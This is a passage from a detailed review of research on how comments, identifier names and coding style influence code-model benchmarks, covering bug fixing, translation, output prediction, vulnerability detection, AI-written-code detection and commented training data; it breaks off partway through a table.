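With comments in both training and testing, DeepSeek-Coder matched 12.8% of the fixes, more than twice its rate without comments. GPT-4.1, which had no special training for the task, improved from 6.1% to 8.6% when the comments were included in its input.

The gain seems to depend on the comments describing the corrected code, because comments written from the buggy code did not help. With comments from the buggy code, CodeT5+ scored 2.9% without comment training and 2.7% with it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models trained with comments had learned from ones that described the right behavior. But the result means the 12.8% is a poor guide to how much comments would help with a real bug, which has no corrected version yet. The researchers acknowledge this and present the experiment as a test of whether comments can matter in principle.

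Exact matching may also exaggerate the benefit. A bug often has several valid fixes, and a description of the developer's fix helps the model choose that one. Some of the additional matches could therefore be for bugs that the model would otherwise have fixed correctly but differently.

When CodeT5+ was trained and tested without the sentence on how the method works, the other four sentences still gave it 91% more exact matches than it made without any comments. Even a general description can reveal a missing step, as the docstring in the example does.

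### When a comment is fair evidence

Real code has comments, so a benchmark that removed them all would be unrealistic. Some bugs are also impossible to identify from the code alone. The bug-fixing study gives the example of a function that consists of `return sorted(list)`, which is correct only if the programmer wanted capital letters to affect the order. Only a comment, a test or some other outside information can show what the programmer wanted, and a model that uses the comment is doing what a good programmer would do.

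Predicting a program's output is different, because the code and the input fully determine the answer. A true comment can save the model some work, but a false one shouldn't change its answer. Translation is closer to output prediction than to repair, since the new program should behave like the old one regardless of the comments. On both tasks, a score overstates how well a model understands code if the model would have failed without the comments.

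### Comments in code translation

In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026) had five models translate 1,100 uncommented programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. They ran each of the more than 80,000 translations against tests. Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini wrote the comments from the same source program that the translating model would see, so these comments could not leak a corrected version, as the bug-fixing comments could.

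Adding comments greatly improved some results and greatly worsened others. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly translated 129 of 250 Python programs into Java without comments, 224 with comments written by GPT-4o-mini, and 113 with its own comments. Code Llama correctly translated 46 of 250 Python programs into Go without comments, but only 13 with comments written by Mistral. Across all combinations, the change in the number of correct translations ranged from −90% to +435%. These extremes come from low baselines, and the 90% loss was a fall from about ten correct programs to one.

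Even an accurate comment can make a model's translation worse. In one example, a Java program prints rows of zeros and ones, and comments written by GPT-4o-mini describe the output as a "grid". Code Llama translated the program correctly into C++ without the comments, but with them it created a variable called `grid` with room for 100 rows and 100 columns, so the translation failed on larger outputs. The original program had no such limit because it printed each character without storing it.

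In another case, comments helped the Granite model translate a Python program into Java. The program adds up remainders to check whether a list contains exactly one odd number. Granite's translation of the uncommented program did not preserve this check. The model translated the program correctly when three comments explained the check and its two outcomes in words.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether fewer comments would work better. For 250 Java and 250 Python programs, they told GPT-4o-mini to choose a third or two thirds of the complex lines and comment only on those. The translations did not improve. But the test changed which lines had comments as well as how many, so it can't show that density itself makes no difference.

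Gupta and colleagues propose adding comments only when a translation without them has failed its tests. They report that this can double the number of correct translations. But the method can't lose a translation that already works, and it gives the model another attempt at each failure, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than from the information in the comments.

### Human-written and AI-written comments

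Most of these experiments use comments written by models, which may help other models more than human comments do. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 200 open-source Java programs that already had human-written comments. They translated each program into Python four times, once without comments, once with the original comments, and once with comments from each of two models. The table gives approximate success rates.

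| Translating model | No comments | Author's comments | DeepSeek's comments | GPT-4o-mini's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 18% | 22% | 25% | 27% |
| Code Llama | 29% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Granite | 44% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 58% | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 68% | 72% | 74% |

AI-written comments helped all five translating models more than the code authors' comments did. Gupta and colleagues think this is because models mostly describe what the code does, while code authors also write about parameters, possible errors and speed. The code authors' comments were also longer, averaging 19 words compared with about five, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of length and content.

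If this result holds for other tasks, adding AI-written comments to a benchmark could make it easier than ordinary human comments would. A model that does well on neatly commented test items may then do worse on a real project whose comments are long, old or irrelevant.

This experiment compares comments on the same human-written code. Comparing how well models read human-written and AI-written programs is harder, because the programs usually differ in other ways. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds. The 800 AI-written programs came from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions written by Code Llama. The human-written programs were 85 solutions to LeetCode problems, which LiveCodeBench turns into 479 questions about the programs' output.

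When Lam and colleagues replaced the names in these programs with neutral ones such as `Var_1`, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points on the AI-written programs and 8.2 on the human-written ones. But the AI-written functions were all already called `f`, so renaming them removed less information. The human-written programs were also more complex. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need human and AI solutions to the same problems, with comments and names treated the same way.

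### False comments and output prediction

Lam and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when the words in a program contradict the code. They removed all the original comments, then asked models to predict the output for a given input. In one condition, they added false descriptions throughout the program, such as a claim that an important variable "is ignored during runtime". In another, they added a single false hint about the result. For example, one function returns 2 for the input `'0011'`, but they wrote beside its last line that the return value is 3.

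Seventeen models without built-in reasoning first had to answer immediately. The false descriptions lowered their accuracy by an average of 12.0 points on the AI-written programs and 16.0 on the human-written ones. The false hint, a comment giving a wrong result, lowered it by 7.1 and 17.8 points, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 7.1 points on the human-written programs with the false descriptions, but 32.1 with the false hint.

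Reasoning made a large difference. The table shows accuracy on the human-written programs for models that answered directly, models prompted to work through the program step by step, and models trained to reason before answering.

| Model | How it answered | No comments | False descriptions | False result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Directly | 64.5 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 94.4 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
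| DeepSeek-V3 | Directly | 67.8 | 39.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Built-in reasoning | 99.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Built-in reasoning | 99.0 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Built-in reasoning | 99.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Built-in reasoning | 100.0 | 94.4 | 71.6 |

When GPT-4o worked step by step, the false result no longer lowered its score, and the false descriptions lowered it by 6.9 points instead of 18.8. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than three points in either case. A model that can trace the program before answering has less need to guess from the comments, so a benchmark that requires an immediate answer may measure a reliance on comments that the same model wouldn't show in normal use.

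OpenAI's o3-mini is the exception. More reasoning made it less vulnerable to false descriptions but more vulnerable to a false result, which cut its accuracy from 100% to 71.6%. The experiment doesn't explain why, but it shows that a model can do well on uncommented code, even with reasoning, and still fail to follow the code when a comment contradicts it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best were already close to 100% without comments, so a useful test of newer models would need harder programs.

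False comments also lengthened the models' reasoning. With the false result, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 2,597 reasoning tokens per human-written problem, compared with 906 without it. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B kept rechecking its answer for more than 32,000 tokens.

Telling the models to ignore comments only partly solved the problem. With false descriptions, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.8% when the model answered directly, and from 70.2% to 82.1% when it worked step by step. Its step-by-step accuracy without any comments was 92.1%, so an evaluator who wants to measure performance on the code alone should remove the comments.

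Lam and colleagues also varied the number of false comments. On the AI-written programs, Qwen models lost more accuracy as the share of possible places with a false comment rose from zero to 100%, and the smaller models declined fastest. Because the added comments were false, the result doesn't imply that a similar number of accurate ones would do any harm.

False comments can even raise a score. In a reversed version of the task, the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it. False descriptions raised the scores of models that answered directly by about 4% on average, compared with no comments. Often more than one input is correct, so a comment that dismisses part of the program can lead the model to try a simple input that happens to work.

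### Misleading comments in real projects

Comments this plainly false are rare in real projects, but commented-out code, which is old code that a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment, is common. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found it in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories and 13% of their files. They tested its effect on two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

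For each of 1,000 test cases, Huang and colleagues cut a defective passage out of a real file, put it back nearby as a comment, and asked coding assistants to fill the gap. The assistants produced more defects than when the file contained no commented-out code or only unrelated commented-out code. Telling them to ignore the defective code reduced the number of defects by at most 21.84%.

In this setup, a model is unusually likely to follow the comment, because it contains the code that used to fill the gap. Programmers also leave old code in a file as a reference, so following it is somewhat reasonable. Still, a benchmark built from real repositories may contain many such comments, and they can lower scores as well as raise them.

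### Names that suggest the wrong purpose

Names influence models much as comments do. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed the functions and variables in a program without changing its structure or behavior. They used either neutral names, such as `func0` and `var0`, or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. In one test, models saw a function and chose between its real description and that of the program the misleading names came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

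| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The three stronger models did almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could identify the function from its code. With misleading names, they chose the wrong description in about a quarter of cases, often following the names instead of the code.

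Misleading names also lowered scores on a test that runs the code models write. Shen and colleagues gave models the beginnings of HumanEval functions to complete. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass@1 was 86.2% with the original names, 89.4% with neutral names and 57.5% with misleading ones. GPT-4o-mini's was 88.2% with the original names, 83.9% with neutral names and 73.2% with misleading ones.

This second result is weaker evidence of poor understanding. The researchers withheld the written description of each problem, so the function's name was one of the few clues to what the missing part should do. In one case, they gave the name `even_odd_count` to a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counts odd and even numbers. The opening line calculates an average, which didn't fit that purpose, but a human programmer might also have given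 more weight to the name.

Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which names shouldn't matter. They selected 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, is clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to identify it. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But the renaming results in *CODECRASH* show that names can matter even when the code determines the answer. The results probably differ because a variable's type is often visible in a single line, whereas predicting an output can take many steps.

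Some scoring methods also give a model credit for repeating words from the code. Shen and colleagues scored summaries of functions with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference description in the same order. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on intact functions, and still scored 15.0 when the researchers shuffled all the tokens in each function, which destroyed the program. Replacing the names with neutral ones, while leaving the functions otherwise intact, lowered the score by the same amount.

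Warnings and extra training reduced the effect of misleading names but didn't remove it. Prompting models to replace the names with neutral ones before answering recovered part of the lost performance. Training CodeT5 on code with neutral names raised its summary score on code with misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score on the original code from 22.6 to 20.9. Names in real code are usually informative, so a model that ignored them would lose useful information. None of the models in the study was trained to reason before answering, and most are several generations old.

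### Benchmarks rewritten in other styles

If comments and names can change a model's answers, a benchmark's coding style could affect how it ranks models. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* (2026) presents BenchPrism, a tool that rewrites existing code benchmarks in different coding styles. Across several benchmarks, models and tasks, the effect of rewriting on scores ranged from a 14.92% drop to a 7.51% rise, and some models changed places in the rankings.

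These figures are the two extremes, so the typical effect must be smaller. Extremes also tend to include some luck. On a benchmark with 200 problems, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way. But even a small effect of style can change a ranking, because leading models are often only a point or two apart. If style affected every model equally, it would make the benchmark easier or harder without changing the order, so the changes in ranking suggest that some models depend on a particular style more than others do.

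In *Code-SPA*, Wen, Chen and colleagues studied the same problem in debugging. They used eight kinds of edits to create poorly styled code and found that models became significantly worse at fixing bugs in it. Their remedy is to restyle the code to suit the model before asking for a fix. That could be useful to a programmer, but in a benchmark each model would then take a slightly different test.

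### How models represent comments

*Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) studied models' reliance on comments through their internal activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The study used three related models with 32 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, its code-specialized version, and QwQ, which reasons before answering. The researchers gave each model Java files with and without their comments, then trained a simple classifier at every layer to tell from the activations whether a file had comments.

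The classifiers' median accuracy was above 90% for all three models, even with only 5% of the training data. Javadocs, the structured descriptions above Java classes and methods, were easier to detect than short comments within the code. So the models clearly represent the presence of comments. This is unsurprising, since removing comments makes a file shorter and leaves less ordinary English in it, and it doesn't show that the models use the information.

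To test that, Imani and colleagues changed the model's activations while it worked, so that the classifier would label a commented file as uncommented, or the reverse. The text of the file stayed the same. Performance on translating, completing and revising code changed by between −90% and +67%. In translation from Java to Python, suppressing the signal for comments usually helped. Suppressing the signal for Javadocs raised the general-purpose model's success rate by 67% but lowered the code-specialized model's.

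The translation test had only 43 commented programs, 12 of them with Javadocs, so a 67% rise could mean as little as going from three correct translations to five. The researchers also didn't try random shifts of the same size, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in general and have nothing to do with comments.

The last experiment avoids part of this problem because it only measures the signal. Imani and colleagues gave the models the same code with ten different instructions, such as finding a bug, writing tests or summarizing the code. The signal for comments was strongest when the models were told to summarize the code and weakest when they were told to complete it. A comment is often a summary, so it makes sense that models would represent comments most strongly when they have to write a summary themselves.

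## Benchmarks that can be solved from surface features alone

Comments and names can help a model with a single item, but style can also predict the answers across a whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each function is correct, using 500 correct functions from a well-maintained library and 500 buggy ones from students' homework. If 80% of the correct functions and 20% of the buggy ones have docstrings, a model that answers "correct" when there is a docstring and "buggy" when there isn't will be right 80% of the time.

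Evaluators can look for such rules with a surface-only baseline. They reduce each item to a few surface features, such as the number of comments, the words it contains or the depth of its indentation. They then train a simple classifier to predict the answers from these features on one part of the benchmark and test it on the rest. Weon and Kang used such a baseline when they discovered that formatting partly revealed which of their programs were buggy.

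### What a high baseline score proves

If a baseline that uses only surface features scores 80%, a model can also score 80% without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The model's 80% is then weak evidence of that ability, however it reached that score.

But this doesn't prove that any particular model used the same cues. A model that traces the code and one that looks for docstrings could both score 80%. They would differ on the 200 functions where the docstring rule gives the wrong answer. The model that follows docstrings would get all of these wrong, while the one that traces the code would probably do about as well on them as on the rest.

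A model trained on the benchmark's own examples, as the baseline was, can learn that docstrings mark correct code in this dataset. A chatbot seeing the questions for the first time could only have picked up a similar assumption elsewhere.

A low baseline score doesn't clear the benchmark, either. A larger model might exploit combinations of cues that a simple classifier misses.

### Word counts and security flaws

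The best-known case in code comes from vulnerability detection, where a model predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on three popular datasets consisting mainly of C code. They gave the classifier only the number of times each word occurred in a function, not the order of the words. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

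The table compares it with the best published detectors. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged functions that the dataset labels vulnerable) and recall (the share of functions labeled vulnerable that the detector flags), and ranges from 0 to 1. The third column, calculated from the second, shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging every function.

| Dataset | Share labeled vulnerable | F1, flag everything | F1, word counts | F1, best detector |
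|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Word counts alone are enough to achieve most of the best score on BigVul, but they are almost useless on DiverseVul. Risse and colleagues note that DiverseVul may have fewer surface cues for models to exploit, but that their result doesn't prove this.

On Devign, accuracy is more informative than F1. The word counts' F1 compares well with the best detector's, but flagging every function as vulnerable would score higher still. Word counts reached 63.2% accuracy and the best detector 67.6%, while calling every function secure would give 52.1%. Word counts therefore achieved about seven tenths of the best detector's improvement over that constant answer.

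Word counts reflect more than style. They cover variable names, which a programmer can change freely, but also calls to functions that copy or release memory, which are a common source of flaws. A classifier that flags these calls has learned a real sign of risk, even if it can't tell a safe call from a dangerous one.

Incorrect labels are stronger evidence against these benchmarks. Two security researchers examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each dataset, and only 39 of those from BigVul were vulnerable. BigVul's creators had labeled every function that a security patch changed, even if the patch only removed whitespace or added comments. If this sample is typical, a perfect detector would flag only 39% of the functions labeled vulnerable, and its F1 couldn't exceed 0.56. The best detector scored 0.96, so it must be predicting the labels rather than actual vulnerabilities.

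Even correct labels couldn't be confirmed from the function alone. In all 151 truly vulnerable functions across the three samples, the flaw depended on code or conditions elsewhere. The `mean` function, for example, crashes on an empty list, but whether it can ever receive one depends on the code that calls it. For 82 of 90 functions labeled secure, the researchers could invent a context that would make the function vulnerable. A detector couldn't be certain from the function alone, but it could still make a reasonable guess, because a function that doesn't check its input is riskier than one that does.

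Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the published detectors rely on spurious cues, though they later call this the only plausible explanation for the high scores. BigVul's label errors make that explanation hard to avoid for scores on that dataset, but they don't show which cues the detectors use.

Editing the functions tests more directly whether detectors depend on features that are falsely associated with vulnerability. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) altered such features and measured how five detectors' predictions changed. Recall fell by up to 29% for detectors that represent a program as a graph, so at least some detectors do depend on these features.

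Another good test is to compare a vulnerable function with its repaired version, because the two share most of their words and nearly all of their style. In an earlier study, Risse and Böhme found that leading detectors could distinguish such pairs barely better than chance. They also found that training detectors to withstand one kind of edit made them overfit to that edit.

### Idiomatic code that runs slower

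A surface-only baseline can also beat language models because of how the researcher chose the test items. In *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* (ICML 2026 workshop), Kotzbauer asked ten models which of two equivalent Python snippets runs faster. One snippet in each pair was idiomatic, meaning it used the form experienced Python programmers prefer. For example, `all(x > 0 for x in xs)` is more idiomatic than a loop that checks each number, but it is slightly slower in most versions of Python.

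The benchmark has 92 pairs of snippets from 16 families of idioms. In every pair, the idiomatic snippet took at least 5% longer than the other. A logistic classifier, which adds up weighted features to make a prediction, got 85 pairs right using 16 syntactic features (an accuracy of 0.924). The best language model got 73 right (0.793).

The selection of pairs could explain the classifier's entire score. Choosing the less idiomatic snippet gives the right answer for all 92 pairs, because the idiomatic one is always slower. A classifier trained on some of the pairs could learn this rule, or an approximation of it, without any information about speed. The language models had no information from which to infer that the benchmark contained only pairs of this kind.

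The 0.924 is also hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't say how Kotzbauer tested the classifier. If the test pairs were also the training pairs, 16 adjustable weights could fit many of the 92 answers by themselves. If they were new pairs from families in the training data, the classifier could recognize the idiom, because each family has only about six pairs on average. Testing it on families left out of training would show whether it had learned something more general, but that could still be a rule to avoid idiomatic code.

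The results for the language models don't depend on the classifier. All ten models scored near zero on at least one family with high reported confidence, and different models failed on different families. Random guessing would rarely produce this pattern in all ten. If each family had six pairs, a model that guessed would have about a one in five chance of missing every pair in some family.

Kotzbauer concludes that the models have style biases that may interfere with their reasoning about speed. Alternatively, they may have learned false facts about particular idioms. Programming advice often recommends an idiom as both cleaner and faster. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Faster or Slower?*, studied 101 Stack Overflow questions about the speed of Python idioms and found that developers were often confused too.

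Adding pairs in which the idiomatic snippet is faster would help separate these explanations. For instance, a list comprehension is usually faster than a loop that appends items one at a time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, always choosing or always avoiding the idiomatic snippet would score 50%. To do better, a classifier would need to know which idioms are slow.

### Comments as a sign of AI authorship

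In AI-code detection, a classifier predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a program. Style is fair evidence here because the task is to identify who wrote the code, not to judge how well it works. But a detector that relies on comments will miss AI-written code if someone deletes the comments, and it may mislabel the work of people who comment carefully as AI-written.

A detector that looks only at comments can do surprisingly well. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describe an entry in a detection competition whose test set included programming languages and kinds of software missing from the training data. They used a decision tree that applies at most two yes-or-no tests to each program. Its only inputs were the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in the comments that are verbs.

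This tree scored 65.6 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI code. With two hand-written rules added, it scored 67.4 and ranked in the top 15% of submissions. A few simple rules were therefore enough to beat most of the competing systems, although comments are far from enough to solve the benchmark.

More powerful classifiers did well only on familiar data. Yotkova and colleagues tried three pretrained code models, which scored 95 to 98 on the validation set and 25 to 49 on a sample of 1,000 test programs. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 33, so the worst model had learned cues that misled it on the new data. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the training set, which was 91% Python. Indentation, for example, is part of Python's syntax but mostly a matter of style in C# or JavaScript.

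Some cues came from outside the code. In about 5,000 of the 500,000 training programs, the name of the programming language stood alone on a line before the code. The name is presumably left over from a code fence, whose opening line often names the language. A rule that labeled these programs AI-written and all others human scored 5 points higher than labeling every program human. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) removes fences from its data for this reason. It also strips the comments from a random 10% of the training programs so that the detector relies less on them.

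#### Accuracy before and after removing comments

Removing comments weakens some detectors more than others, depending on their method. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares two versions of a small code model, one trained further on AI-written files and the other on human-written ones. It scores a file by the average difference between the log-probabilities the two versions give each token. The test set has 2,541 human-written files and 11,773 written wholly or partly by AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

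*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that detect LLM-generated code without training examples. The simplest method flags a program as LLM-generated if a language model gives its tokens a high average log-probability. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used trained classifiers to identify which language model wrote a program.

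The first and third rows of the table use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector and measure | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Liu and colleagues' detector, AUROC | 0.837 | 0.802 |
| Same detector, AI files caught with 1% false alarms | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| Average log-probability, code by CodeGemma, AUROC | 0.827 | 0.677 |
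| CodeBERT, identifying the model, accuracy | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| BERT, identifying the model, accuracy | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| DistilBERT, identifying the model, accuracy | 93.8% | 91.0% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, but the loss from removing comments looks much more serious in the second. The AUROC in the first row covers every possible threshold, while the second row uses one strict enough to flag only 1% of human files. A university checking homework would need a threshold that strict, and the detector would then catch fewer than half as many AI-written files without comments as with them.

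Xu, Liu and colleagues also scored the comments alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.744 for code tokens alone. The comments were therefore more revealing, although the code also contained plenty of evidence. For the code-only score, the researchers seem to have left the comments out of the average without deleting them from the files. If so, the comments could still affect the probabilities of the code that followed, and deleting them might reduce the AUROC by a different amount.

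That influence may explain why the log-probability method lost so much. An AI-written comment often describes the next few lines, which makes them easier to predict. Without the comment, the code is less predictable and so looks more human. Ashkenazi and colleagues propose a method that asks a language model to guess the programming task from the code, then measures how predictable the code is given that task. With all comments stripped, this method still averaged an AUROC of 0.942 on MBPP and 0.907 on APPS, another set of Python problems.

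In *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2024) first remove comments and empty lines, partly to prevent evasion. Their detector then has a language model rewrite the program and measures how much the result resembles the original, because models tend to change AI-written code less than human code. According to Ashkenazi and colleagues, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 on MBPP, depending on which model wrote the code. So AI-written code is recognizable without comments, at least on short problems and with models from 2023 and 2024.

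#### Indentation and blank lines

Layout can be a stronger cue than comments in some datasets. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on features covering layout, comments, names and program structure. It scored an F1 of 0.971 on 100,000 test programs, slightly above the 0.965 of a classifier using CodeBERT's representations of the code. The most useful features were the average numbers of leading spaces and tabs and the share of blank lines. Comments and docstrings contributed less.

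In Xu, Liu and colleagues' data, layout was a much weaker cue. A classifier given only whitespace had an average AUROC of 0.600, and no more than 0.67 even on files written entirely by AI. A likely reason is how they built the data. For the main set of AI files, one model summarized a human file and another wrote a new file from the summary, so each AI file had the same purpose as a human one. When the human and AI programs in a dataset come from different sources, a detector can score well by learning how each source formats its code.

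Xu, Liu and colleagues also removed all indentation and blank lines from the test files, reduced other whitespace to single spaces, and ran their detector again without retraining it. Its AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.802, almost the same drop as when they left out the comments. For files in which AI had only filled gaps in human code, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.601 to 0.619, so layout had been hurting detection there.

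## Commented and restyled code in training data

Developers sometimes add comments to the code a model is trained on, or have another model rewrite that code in a cleaner style, and the trained model then passes more tests. Most of the scores below come from running the model's code, often on HumanEval, which presents each problem as a docstring. Training on commented code could improve a model's programming ability, or it could mainly make the model more familiar with HumanEval's format.

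### Docstrings as prompts

A HumanEval prompt is the opening of a function: a line with its name and arguments, then a docstring describing what it should do. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) puts the number of tests at seven to nine per problem. In this format, the `mean` problem would look like this:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers.

    >>> mean([2, 4, 6])
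    4.0
    """
```

A HumanEval problem gives the model a function's signature and docstring, and the model has to write the body. Most of the models in these experiments are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so they process the problem as an unfinished file. If a base model's training data contained millions of functions with accurate docstrings, it has already been trained on this task.

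MBPP is a useful contrast to HumanEval because its problems are plain-language descriptions with tests (*A Stronger Teacher Within*, 2026). A typical problem is "Write a function to find the perimeter of a square". If commented training data raises a model's score on HumanEval but not on MBPP, the difference in problem format is a likely reason.

Training on code with docstrings is still useful, since programmers often write a docstring and let an AI model complete the function. A gain limited to that format is real but narrow, and it is misleading when people treat HumanEval as a measure of general programming ability.

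### SantaCoder's comment filter

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering training files by their share of comments improves a model. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack, a large public collection of code. Assuming that good code is well documented, they removed files whose ratio of comments to code, measured in characters, was below 1%. They also removed those above 80%, which they had found to be of poor quality. This cut the volume of data by about a fifth.

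The baseline is the same model trained for the same number of steps without this filter. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Language | HumanEval, baseline | HumanEval, comment filter | MBPP, baseline | MBPP, comment filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12 | 14 | 27 | 30 |
| Java | 10 | 11 | 23 | 22 |
| JavaScript | 12 | 12 | 25 | 25 |

With the comment filter, only Python improved by more than a point. Removing more near-duplicate files, a step unrelated to comments, had a similar effect in Python, raising scores by 1 point on HumanEval and 4 on MBPP. When the models had to fill in a missing line exactly, the comment filter raised the Python score by 2 points and lowered the Java and JavaScript scores by 2 points each.

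Ben Allal and colleagues used versions of both benchmarks that give the model a description and the function's first line, so MBPP doesn't work as a contrast. The filter also selected whole files, so even a large gain could have come from better code in the commented files rather than from the comments.

### Adding comments to existing programs

In *Code Needs Comments*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on 4,394 programs that GPT-4 had commented, then used it to add comments to millions of Python files. To keep the code unchanged, their software copied each line of code from the original file and let the model write only the comments.

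They then trained several models on the results, using 40 billion tokens in each run. The table shows pass@1 for Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Comment density is the share of characters that are in comments, not counting spaces.

| Further training data | Comment density | Tokens in dataset | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.25 | 20.81 |
| Python files with all comments removed | 0% | 16.7 billion | 16.46 | 19.00 |
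| Same files with their original comments | 21.9% | 20.8 billion | 17.07 | 20.40 |
| Same files with Code Llama's comments added | 32.6% | 21.5 billion | 23.17 | 29.20 |

Song and colleagues compare the version without comments to the most heavily commented one. HumanEval rose from 16.46 to 23.17 and MBPP from 19.00 to 29.20, and they conclude that a higher comment density improves the model. (Their text gives the higher density as 38.23%, but that figure belongs to a smaller dataset.)

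The row with the original comments makes this conclusion doubtful. Those comments raised the density from zero to 21.9% but added only 0.6 points on HumanEval (one problem out of 164) and 1.4 on MBPP. Code Llama's comments raised the density by another 10.7 percentage points but added 6.1 points on HumanEval and 8.8 on MBPP. The source or content of the comments must have mattered more than their amount.

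One likely reason is that Llama 2 learned from comments written by a stronger coding model. Before any of this training, Code Llama scored 31.10 on HumanEval, compared with Llama 2's 12.25. Code Llama had also learned to write comments from GPT-4. A comment that explains why a loop stops early, for example, gives the weaker model information it might not have inferred from the code. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be seen as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

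The difference in dataset size is a less likely explanation. Every run used 40 billion tokens, so Llama 2 went through the uncommented files about 2.4 times and the heavily commented ones about 1.9 times. The heavily commented run therefore included less code but produced the higher score, although the extra repetition might have made the uncommented data slightly less useful.

Code Llama's comments also seem to have made Llama 2's first answer more reliable without helping it solve more problems overall. With ten attempts per problem, Llama 2 solved 38.84% of HumanEval after training with the added comments and 39.06% with only the original ones. On MBPP, it solved 49.34% and 50.90%, respectively. The MBPP figures may contain an error, because the paper reports a higher score with the original comments for five attempts (52.45%) than for ten.

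#### Comments by Code Llama for Code Llama

For Llama 2, the gain was larger on MBPP than on HumanEval, so practice with docstrings can't fully explain it. Song and colleagues trained Code Llama on 6.54 million files that had passed their quality filters, with and without the added comments. The comments raised its HumanEval score from 33.54 to 39.02 but lowered its MBPP score from 44.80 to 43.00, which fits the docstring explanation better.

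This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because both runs used the same files and a version of Code Llama itself wrote the comments. GPT-4's only influence was through the examples that taught that model how to comment. Song and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on MBPP to the difference between the benchmark's format and the way they placed comments in the code.

Code Llama's advantage on HumanEval disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. The model trained on commented files then scored 65.85, compared with 66.46 for the one trained on the original dataset. On MBPP, it led 58.60 to 55.80. The HumanEval advantage may have disappeared because instruction tuning taught both models to handle docstring prompts, which the comments had already taught one of them. But the original dataset in this comparison was also unfiltered, so the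 comments weren't the only difference.

### SwallowCode, stage by stage

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, had a language model rewrite both code and comments. They built their dataset, SwallowCode, from Python files in The Stack v2. To test each processing stage, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changed only the code between runs. The table shows the final pass@1 on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests.

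| Code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 36.9 | 31.4 |
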